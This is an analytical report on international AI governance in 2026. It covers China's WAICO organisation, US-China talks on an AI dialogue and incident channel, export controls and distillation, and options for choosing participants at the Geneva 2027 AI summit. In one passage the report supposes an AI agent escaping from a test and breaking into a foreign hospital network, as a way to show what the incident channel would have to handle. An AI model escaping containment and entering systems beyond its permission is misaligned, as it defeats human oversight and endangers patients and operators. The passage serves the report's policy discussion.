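|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
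| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37, and by 19 August the total was 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). China counts all 38 as founding members.

The list gives some support to China's claim to represent countries that others had overlooked. Only four of the original 29 (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. But most of the overlooked countries have not joined WAICO either. The UN's experts counted 118 of them, and WAICO has 38 members, not all of them from that group, so more than 80 of the 118 are still outside.

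WAICO is not purely an organization of the Global South either, since its founders include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026) describes all the founders as part of the Global South and contrasts them with the wealthy members of the Global Partnership on AI, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organizations.

The membership extends beyond China's political friends. Cuba, Belarus, Iran and Russia have obvious reasons to join a body that the United States does not control, but Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large democracies that deal with both China and the United States. Kenya is the most interesting case because it was also a founding member of the institute network, which has never admitted China. The Kenyan government evidently saw no contradiction in working on testing methods with the United States and Britain while joining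 an organization in Shanghai.

The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 country or EU member state signed. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have money or expertise that WAICO could use, are not among the 37 states named in Chinese and press reports. India also stayed out. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons. It argues that India risks isolation because many of its partners in BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies, joined just before India was due to host the group's summit.

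India had already joined the American-led Pax Silica. The EU has too, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. China nevertheless invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to a report by the Brussels news service Rapporteur, which Zerkalo.az relays. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States too, in an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

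China risked little by making these invitations, since it could expect both invitees to decline. They still distinguish WAICO from the institute network, which has not invited China. If the United States accepted, that would test China's intentions, because WAICO would gain a member able to offer the others money and technology on a scale similar to China's.

### A public good for the Global South

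Xi told the Shanghai conference on 17 July that China had answered "the call of the Global South" by founding WAICO. Chinese officials present AI as an international public good that should benefit every country. Guterres seemed sympathetic. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

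Xi also promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years. It would set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and bring its Mazu weather-warning system to thirty countries. The 5,000 places amount to about a thousand a year for the whole developing world, which is useful but hardly enough to close the gap between countries.

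Xiong explains the thinking behind this by drawing on Shen Yi, the Fudan University scholar who had commented on the Bletchley summit. Shen distinguishes between giving a country access to someone else's AI and helping it develop the ability to build and run its own. A government that rents access to a foreign model depends on the owner and the owner's government. If it has trained engineers, local data and a model on its own computers, nobody else can switch the service off.

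On 12 June 2026 the United States applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, and the company said it had to restrict foreign access, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. This would have made the argument for independence from American suppliers more convincing to many of the governments in Shanghai a month later.

In economics, a public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. Freely downloadable models come close to this, and Chinese companies have released several of the best. Chips, electricity and places on training courses do not, because China has to decide who gets them. The term therefore fits the models well, but it makes the rest of China's offer sound less like ordinary foreign aid.

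### A vehicle for Chinese standards

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to write the rules for AI. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, says the organization shows Beijing's ambition to lead in AI standards and infrastructure. Analysts interviewed by Reuters and cited by Financial Express think China wants to do more than produce good models, and would use cheap, open models and a coalition of friendly governments to influence how others use AI.

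The argument about standards is that they could favor Chinese companies without China giving anyone an order. For example, a WAICO working group might agree on how a hospital AI system should store its data, connect to other software and prove that it is accurate. Chinese engineers would write most of the draft, because they have the most experience and their government pays for the meetings. Chinese systems would then meet the standard from the start, while American and European companies would have to redesign their products before bidding for a contract from a health ministry in Zambia or Laos. Once hospitals had trained their staff on the Chinese system, changing to another would be expensive. The Business Times makes the general point that WAICO can influence how countries adopt AI without any formal authority over them.

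Influence could plausibly grow this way, and China's conduct in the International Telecommunication Union gives critics a reason to expect it. But WAICO has not yet published a standard. A common standard could also give buyers more choice by letting a ministry combine parts from several suppliers. The effect will depend partly on whether the working groups accept drafts from other countries and whether a foreign company can obtain a certificate as easily as a Chinese one.

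The United States has a stake in what it criticizes, since both it and China want other countries to build on their technology. Kratsios had gone to New Delhi with loans and volunteers to help other countries buy American AI, and Stanciuc describes Washington as telling countries to choose a side. China has pursued the same goal through an organization with a charter and a Council, where Indonesia and Brazil can at least object.

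China's account and the critics' account are mostly compatible. A government can pay for something useful in order to gain influence, and the recipients may understand this and accept it. Guo's statement in November supports both accounts. He said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, which would help members use AI better and would probably lead many of them to buy more Chinese technology.

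Catastrophic risk gets little attention in either account. WAICO's aims include the word "safe", and Iran has proposed a department for AI ethics, but none of the plans that Xi and Guo described involves testing advanced models. A scientist who wanted to compare Chinese and Western methods for detecting dangerous abilities would currently make more progress through CnAISDA's members or the meetings in Singapore.

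### Did exclusion create WAICO?

Supporters of inviting China to Bletchley had warned that the country would build its own forums if others shut it out. Chinese state media later gave exclusion as a reason for WAICO. A CGTN commentary (2025), published days after Li's proposal, called existing efforts "partial and often exclusionary".

The commentary's three examples are odd. China had no part in the G7's process on generative AI, but it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and two Chinese experts had sat on the UN's advisory body. The complaint makes more sense on behalf of the countries China hoped to recruit, most of which had attended none of these meetings.

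The order of events also counts against exclusion as the main cause. Xi was already calling for an international institution in October 2023, when Britain had invited China to its summit and the institute network did not yet exist. One month after Li's proposal, the General Assembly created a universal forum in which China had the same place as every other state. If China had mainly wanted to be included, it could have stopped there, but it went on preparing WAICO for another eleven months.

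China has also been founding international organizations in other fields. SESEC mentions the World Data Organization, which came before WAICO, and China has hosted the World Internet Conference for more than a decade. Beijing seems to want institutions that are based in China and reflect its view of sovereignty, and would probably have wanted one for AI in any case.

China's exclusion may better explain why the plan changed. In 2023 China looked to the UN for an institution, and by 2025 it was offering to host one. In between, the United States launched the institute network without China and tightened its chip controls again. In July 2025, three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration published an AI plan in which it promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington would resist them in any forum the United States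 had helped design. PolicyCN links WAICO to the export controls in particular, and at the 2026 conference Xi complained about countries that overstretch "national security".

The controls gave China a grievance that many other governments shared, and they probably drew more governments to the signing ceremony than exclusion from other forums did. If the institute network had admitted China in 2024, Beijing would have lost one of its arguments, and a Chinese laboratory might now be taking part in the joint tests. But Laos and Zambia would still have had no institute to send and would still have wanted the training places.

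## The United States and China: talks between two governments

The institute network has no Chinese member and WAICO has no American one, so neither can settle anything between the two countries that build most of the world's advanced AI. Their governments have discussed AI directly, on and off, since 2024. By late November 2026, both had confirmed that they had agreed on a regular dialogue and on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials claimed much more than that, mostly in comments to reporters.

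### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met in California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials from both governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and explained how their countries dealt with the risks of AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

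The two governments never held a second round, and neither has fully explained why. One possible reason is that China apparently saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States. It put the head of its foreign ministry's North American department in charge, while Washington sent technology specialists. China's main grievance was the chip controls, which the Americans regarded as a security measure and did not want to negotiate. Donald Trump won the election that November, and his administration took office with little interest in AI safety talks of any kind.

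Biden and Xi reached one agreement before the change of government. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this. The promise required little of either government, because neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance. It also didn't cover software that might be used to warn a president of incoming missiles, although someone who acts on a false warning is only nominally in control. But both governments put the promise in writing, which they have not done with any later understanding about military AI.

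### From Beijing to Washington

The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Treasury secretaries don't usually handle AI safety, but Bessent was already negotiating about tariffs, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China.

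The two economic teams met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the teams discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

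Trump did not expect much from the summit itself. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave the subject of AI guardrails "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He was at best half right about China, because Xi asked the two countries to "jointly prevent abuse and misuse" of AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry (Sputnik, *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits*, 2026). Xi also objected to the two countries erecting barriers against each other, presumably meaning the chip controls.

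After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The White House list, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the channel is for "AI incidents". The dialogue is the seventh of its eight items.

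The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and went on writing "AI". The White House was thus willing to announce as agreed a term that China had merely declined to dispute. Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, plainly means AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, so a strict reader of the American text might think that the channel covers no incident that could happen today, but the difference will probably do no harm.

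### What the channel would have to do

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a Chinese hospital group. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and may blame the American government. Through a channel between the two governments, American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident and say which servers to block. But they could do this only if the company had noticed and reported the escape, and Chinese officials would still have to believe them. The channel therefore depends on rules that make companies report accidents to their own governments, and on evidence that one side can show the other without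 revealing how the system works.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 mainly so that leaders could explain what their own governments were doing. But an AI accident may begin in a private laboratory and surprise officials in both governments equally.

A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have already discussed a dozen minor incidents are more likely to answer a call about a serious one, and to believe what they hear.

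### Shenzhen and the claims that followed

The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in his speech of 10 November, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange testing methods and share good practice in keeping human judgement in command, neither of which was on China's September list. The plan is also in some tension with Trump's remarks to reporters after the September summit, when, according to CBS News, he said that America led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". The two positions are compatible if the Americans share only their testing procedures, and not their models or test questions.

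Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but admitted that AI had "some bad elements". Xi called for coordination on safety. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

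Trump made larger claims at the White House on 20 November, after the Americans had returned home, saying that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump had rejected global regulation the day before, but he was not necessarily contradicting himself, since a president can accept limits that he negotiates with one rival and refuse limits that other governments write. He had clearly changed his mind since September. Growing technology outages in the United States, which KJZZ says had led him to replace his cyber director, may have been part of the reason.

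On the same day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI-controlled gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first rule but probably not the second.

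According to VOA, the understanding does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's claim with Xinhua's account, in which Xi wanted AI in general to remain under human control. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but his government has not publicly committed to it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

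| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders will use it | China respects the American wording |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Not on the September list |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi wants AI under human control |
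| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed, according to Trump | No specific mechanism reported |

Only the dialogue and the incident channel are in both governments' published texts. The military understanding would be the most valuable of the American claims if China confirmed it, because it goes beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He argued that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommended. A human would then take part in every decision but have very little influence on it.

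### Chips

Washington restricts sales of the best AI chips to China because developers need large numbers of them to train and run advanced models. Chinese companies could partly avoid the restrictions by renting access to these chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's new rule, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, restricts this practice and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. The best chip that Chinese buyers can still get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few.

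Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. Bessent, who leads the talks with China, therefore also runs a department that helped write the controls China most objects to. He is well placed to trade changes in those controls for Chinese concessions, and Chinese negotiators know it. Political pressure in Washington favoured stricter controls that month, because Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation a smear. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept it having none.

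The new rule did not stop the meeting, and Xi still asked for coordination on safety, so the controls do not make talks impossible. They do more damage by making each side suspect that the other wants to use safety to slow it down. Asia Times (2026) reports a common view in Chinese state media that the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead. Trump told reporters in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". This suspicion will make it very hard for negotiators to discuss delaying a dangerous model. They should find it easier to discuss warnings about accidents, which do not slow either side down.

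Bessent would reply that the controls are a safety measure. He told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. This is a reasonable position for an American official, but it gives China little reason to cooperate, because it treats China's weakness as part of safety. The controls may also stop working. Chinese commentators expect each new restriction to speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and Trump said much the same on 20 November. If they are right, the United States will eventually be unable to slow China down, and it would help if the two governments had some experience of talking by then.

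### Accusations of copying

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by a method called distillation. A developer sends a rival's model an enormous number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. Asia Times expected intellectual property and the risks of frontier models to top the September agenda, but China's list of outcomes does not mention intellectual property.

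The accusation makes joint testing harder because a safety tester and someone copying a model both send it thousands of difficult questions and keep the answers. If a Chinese institute asked an American model 50,000 questions about network security, the model's owner could not easily tell whether the institute was looking for dangers or gathering training data. The two governments could agree on a list of approved testers, or each could test its own country's models by a common procedure.

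Copying a model can be a safety problem, since the new model may pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards. This would be a reasonable topic for a dialogue on AI risks, but the Chinese delegation would probably hear an accusation of theft. They would have some reason to, because American companies also lose money from copying.

### Why the two might do better alone

The best reason for talks between only the United States and China is that these two governments have authority over most of the companies that build frontier models. If both required developers to test, before release, whether new models could help someone make biological weapons, the rule would cover nearly all of the most capable models. Twenty countries asked the UN for such a rule in September, but most of them have no leading developer to apply it to. An agreement between the United States and China would leave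 out a few important companies, such as Mistral in France, but it would cover far more of the danger than an agreement among all other countries.

Secrecy is also easier between two parties. A government whose AI system has got into a foreign power grid may be willing to admit this privately to one rival but not to 190 governments and the press. Military AI also suits closed talks, and the UN's new bodies can't discuss it. However, outsiders then have to rely on what each side chooses to tell them. The confusion over what Xi agreed to in Shenzhen is a fairly mild example of the problems this can cause.

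The need for speed is a good argument for a direct channel between the United States and China, but not for limiting that channel to two countries. Malicious software can spread around the world in hours, too fast for a yearly conference to help, but two duty officers with an agreed form of words could deal with it. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments took only months to negotiate a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The United States and China have good reason to go first with AI, because each is especially likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. They would lose little by passing warnings on to other countries.

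### What other countries lose

If the escaped agent in the earlier example had entered a hospital network in Nairobi, Kenyan officials would have had no channel to use. They would have depended on the US government to tell them, and it has proposed the system for threats to national security, presumably its own and China's. The two governments could also agree to neglect some problems. For example, neither has an urgent reason to care whether models' safeguards work in Swahili, which the institute network has at least tested.

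Talks between two governments also depend heavily on the two people at the top. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This dependence is a weakness. The Geneva talks did not outlast the president who started them, and Trump went from no guardrails to joint guardrails in eight weeks and could go back as quickly. Having officials run a channel day to day would make it more likely to survive a quarrel or an election, and so would a written agreement on when to use it.

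Safety is at risk of becoming a bargaining item because the same officials handle AI and trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of the consultations on economic and trade issues. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne expects the presidents to decide in December whether it continues. China could delay the incident channel until it gets better terms on chips. The United States could relax a chip control that protects its security in return for soybean sales. Neither country is known to have done this.

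The connection with trade also helps by giving both sides a reason to keep meeting. The Geneva talks had no such connection and ended after one day. But the governments may put off AI until they have made progress on easier issues. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the governments might want to start with something easy in order to build trust. The Board of Trade, which the presidents created at their earlier summits, held its first meeting on 13 November. There is no comparable meeting of AI officials in the accounts from Shenzhen.

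### A substitute for wider forums, or a help to them

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, on 14 and 15 December. The summit will be at Trump National Doral, a golf resort that the president's family owns (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who say that the United States has stripped the G20's agenda of substance and treats the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet. According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". The Trump administration seems to want talks between the two countries instead of wider ones.

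China, by contrast, has kept building WAICO while it talks to the United States. This lets it present itself to other governments as the power that still wants to include them, although it too prefers to settle the most sensitive questions with the United States.

Bilateral and multilateral talks have coexisted before. The United States and China backed each other's UN resolutions in the year of the Geneva meeting, and both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration before their own talks had resumed. So they can agree on a vague text without a bilateral process, but they probably need one for anything demanding, such as common tests or a duty to report accidents. A larger forum can't make much progress on these while its two most important members refuse to discuss them with each other.

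An exchange of testing methods would show fairly quickly whether the talks help. If American officials compared procedures with Chinese laboratories, Britain and Japan would find it hard to explain why the institute network could not do the same. Once the two governments have agreed on what counts as an incident and what form a warning should take, they could publish both without revealing secrets. Other countries could then use the documents to set up their own channels.

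## Geneva 2027: four ways of choosing the participants

Switzerland will host the next AI summit at Palexpo, a Geneva exhibition centre, on 21 and 22 June 2027. It will be the first in the series since the United States and China resumed their own talks on AI, so other governments can use it to ask what the two have agreed. Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, and its officials present its neutrality as an advantage. They still have to decide whom to invite, and the series has no agreed rule for doing so. Velasco and colleagues proposed one in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo they wrote before the Paris summit and posted to a public archive of research papers in January 2026.

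### What Switzerland has planned

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Council chose two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit.

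The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. A year earlier, it expected to pay from its existing budget and sponsorship, at no additional cost to the state (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It now promises that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. It did not name the sponsors in the August announcement or say how much they would pay.

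Switzerland is not known to have published a full guest list or selection criteria. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, mainly wants ministers responsible for AI to attend, rather than presidents and prime ministers. cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) also reports that Switzerland will invite the states that have already hosted, which are Britain, South Korea, France and India. The United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, is a partner for the Geneva summit, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*.

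A meeting of ministers has a small diplomatic advantage. Newspapers treated absences at Bletchley as snubs, and they are less likely to do that if nobody expects a president to attend.

Organisers have consulted outsiders about the programme. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026) describes an invitation-only roundtable in April and an open call for written suggestions. The government also plans a series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

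Rösti wants a joint declaration that the Emirates can develop further in 2028, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). But Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that members of all six groups in the lower house of parliament want the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding statements of intent. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, writes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept their motion. The severe risks that France and India left out of their texts may therefore return to the agenda.

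### Does a neutral host make a neutral summit?

Earlier hosts named their summits after a theme, which was safety, action or impact. The Swiss left out a theme and called theirs the Geneva AI Summit. Katharina Frey, an adviser at the foreign ministry, said that the name "truly aligns with our core values of neutrality", according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).

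Velasco and colleagues recommend neutral venues because, they argue, the major AI powers are more likely to attend. This is plausible, and American and Chinese officials did hold their first talks on AI in Geneva, but the record of the summit series gives it little support. Britain, a close American ally, persuaded both powers to endorse a text about catastrophic harm. France, another ally, won China's endorsement but not America's. The wording of the text and the party in power in Washington mattered more than the host's alliances. A neutral host might matter more if relations between the two powers worsened, for instance if their trade truce lapsed in January.

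Swiss neutrality concerns wars and military alliances, and it has never barred the government from having opinions. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the Russian government has since said it no longer regards the country as neutral. Switzerland has also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which covers human rights and discrimination, and in 2025 the government hoped to use the summit to highlight fundamental rights. India's declaration did not mention human rights. China had accepted a mention of them in Paris, so Switzerland could probably restore it without losing China, but doing so would be a choice about values.

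In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not govern AI alone, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. His appeal favours neither Washington nor Beijing, but it takes a side in the dispute over who should make the rules, and small states have an obvious interest in that position.

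The Swiss government's commercial interests are easier to see. Rösti said its main aim was to show AI companies how attractive Switzerland is, and its second was to make progress in international cooperation. He supports regulation but wants as little as possible, because too much could keep companies away. A host that treats the United States and China fairly can still favour AI developers over people who want rules for them.

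Andrey argues that the United States has capital and China has mass, while Switzerland has the trustworthiness that both lack. He wants to use that reputation by having a Swiss cybersecurity institute test AI systems independently, much as a government laboratory in Spiez tests for chemical and biological hazards. A tester in a third country could help, since neither power will easily believe the other's results. But the institute would need companies to give it access to their models, and being in Switzerland does not guarantee that.

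### The four models

Thirty people signed the memo. They include Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley as Sunak's adviser, five people at organisations based in China, and two employees of Google DeepMind. The signatories warn that, with so many authors, nobody should assume each of them agrees with every recommendation.

Velasco and colleagues compare four ways of choosing participants. The series has so far used host's choice. A host can match the guests to its agenda and decide quickly, but the guest list may change a good deal from one summit to the next. Velasco and colleagues suggest that a host could reduce this problem by consulting the previous and next hosts.

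With fixed criteria, the forum consists of a set group of states that meet conditions the members agreed beforehand. The same governments meet each time, which makes it easier to follow up on promises, and outsiders know what they would have to do to join. Fair conditions are hard to agree on. The memo's table of options suggests AI development, regulatory frameworks and "FLOP?", a unit of computing work (the question mark is in the original). The memo also warns that a few powerful members could dominate.

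A core group plus guests gives some states a permanent place and lets the host invite others, such as a country that has just started testing models. This keeps the continuity of a fixed membership, but the guests may resent their lower status.

The last model is open to all, perhaps with measures to balance the regions, which makes the forum more legitimate but less effective. The New Delhi summit came closest to this model and produced a correspondingly weak text, although the Trump administration's views would probably have weakened the text of a smaller meeting too.

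None of the four models determines how much say a participant gets. A government might only observe, or it might also join the discussion, negotiate the text and sign it. In practice, a guest that helps write the declaration can have more influence than a permanent member that only attends.

### The recommended two tracks

Velasco and colleagues recommend combining fixed criteria with the core-and-guests model by dividing each summit into two tracks. The core track would cover the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks and differences between national regulations. The broad track would cover how AI can serve the public interest.

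They suggest four criteria for the core track:

- national AI capability;
- jurisdiction over organisations that develop the most advanced AI;
- a concentration of expert talent;
- existing or developing regulation.

Members would review the criteria periodically. The sixteen candidates in the memo are the EU, Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The host would invite a wider range of countries to the broad track, and a steering committee of core members could propose others.

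The memo argues for a small core because countries with fewer resources already take part in other institutions that deal with AI in general. At the time of writing, it identified no other forum dedicated to governing the most capable systems. It also proposes concentrating political declarations on the core track, so that governments negotiate over the dangers of advanced AI rather than over everything at once.

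The core members would also run the series. They would bid to host each summit and vote on the bids two years ahead, with regions taking turns where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would then plan together, an arrangement diplomats call a troika. Similarly, three successive presidencies of the Council of the EU share an 18-month programme. The core members' steering committee would keep a plan covering several years and set the agenda for advanced AI. The host would set the broad track's agenda and make the final decision on what its summit produced.

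A small permanent team would keep the records from one summit to the next. Velasco and colleagues prefer this to a full secretariat, partly because a secretariat is subject to the politics of the organization that houses it. The OECD, for example, has the staff to do the job, but China is not a member. The core would also meet between the yearly summits to discuss the science and check on earlier promises.

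### Six countries under each model

The table below uses six countries to illustrate the difference the choice of model makes. Velasco and colleagues did not make this comparison. The two columns for host's choice show which countries took part in, or endorsed, the summits at Bletchley and New Delhi. The next two columns use the memo's list of sixteen candidates.

| Country | Host's choice: Bletchley | Host's choice: New Delhi | Fixed criteria | Core plus guests | Open to all |
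|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In | In | In | Core | In |
| China | In | In | In | Core | In |
| India | In | In, as host | In | Core | In |
| Kenya | In | In | Out | Guest, if invited | In |
| Switzerland | In | In | Out | Guest, if invited | In |
| Russia | Out | In | Out | Guest, if invited | In |

Under the two-track plan, the United States, China and India would join both tracks, and the other three could join only the broad one.

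The three largest countries qualify under every model. The argument over inviting China, which took up much of 2023, would hardly arise unless someone added a test of political values. Such a test would exclude China and Russia, and might raise awkward questions about the United Arab Emirates.

Whether Russia is included depends most on the host. Britain excluded it and India admitted it, and neither had to justify its decision by a published rule. Switzerland will also have to decide, and Russia may not want to attend.

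Kenya does badly under fixed criteria because it has no leading developer. Yet it is a founding member of the institute network and has taken part in joint tests of how models behave in different languages. India had not taken part in the tests the network published. The proposed core would include China, which is not in the network, but would leave out Kenya, although both countries have something to contribute.

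Switzerland's result is the oddest. Only core members could host under the memo's rules, and Switzerland is not on the list, so the rules would have prevented the Geneva summit. The memo also favors neutral venues. Its rules would allow one in Singapore, India or the Emirates, but not in Switzerland, the country best known for offering them.

The fixed-criteria column is also less certain than it looks. The memo does not specify how many criteria a country must meet or how to measure them. Switzerland has strong universities, a public language model called Apertus and a large supercomputer. It has no AI law of its own, but a senior official says in NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit* that the country is gradually bringing the principles of the Council of Europe convention into domestic law. Its case does not look obviously weaker than that of Spain or the Netherlands, which are both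 on the list. Russia trains its own language models and has many good engineers, so a generous reading of the criteria could admit it. Someone would still have to judge which countries qualify, as hosts now judge whom to invite.

### Companies at the table

Velasco and colleagues want leading AI companies in the core track as well. The companies know the systems best and would have to carry out much of what governments agreed. Leaving them out would put states more clearly in charge, but the discussion would be less technical and might have less effect. Velasco and colleagues think choosing the companies would be fairly easy because there are only a handful. They name none, so it is unclear whether Chinese companies, which were missing from Britain's session on testing, would be included.

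The proposal is less clear about what status the companies would have. In one place it adds them to the core track, with observer status as an alternative if only countries can be members. Elsewhere it treats them as observers. The core would choose the hosts and set the agenda on advanced AI, so a company with a vote would help decide whether governments discussed its own obligations. Google DeepMind would surely qualify for a place, and two of its employees co-wrote the proposal. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to prefer observer status.

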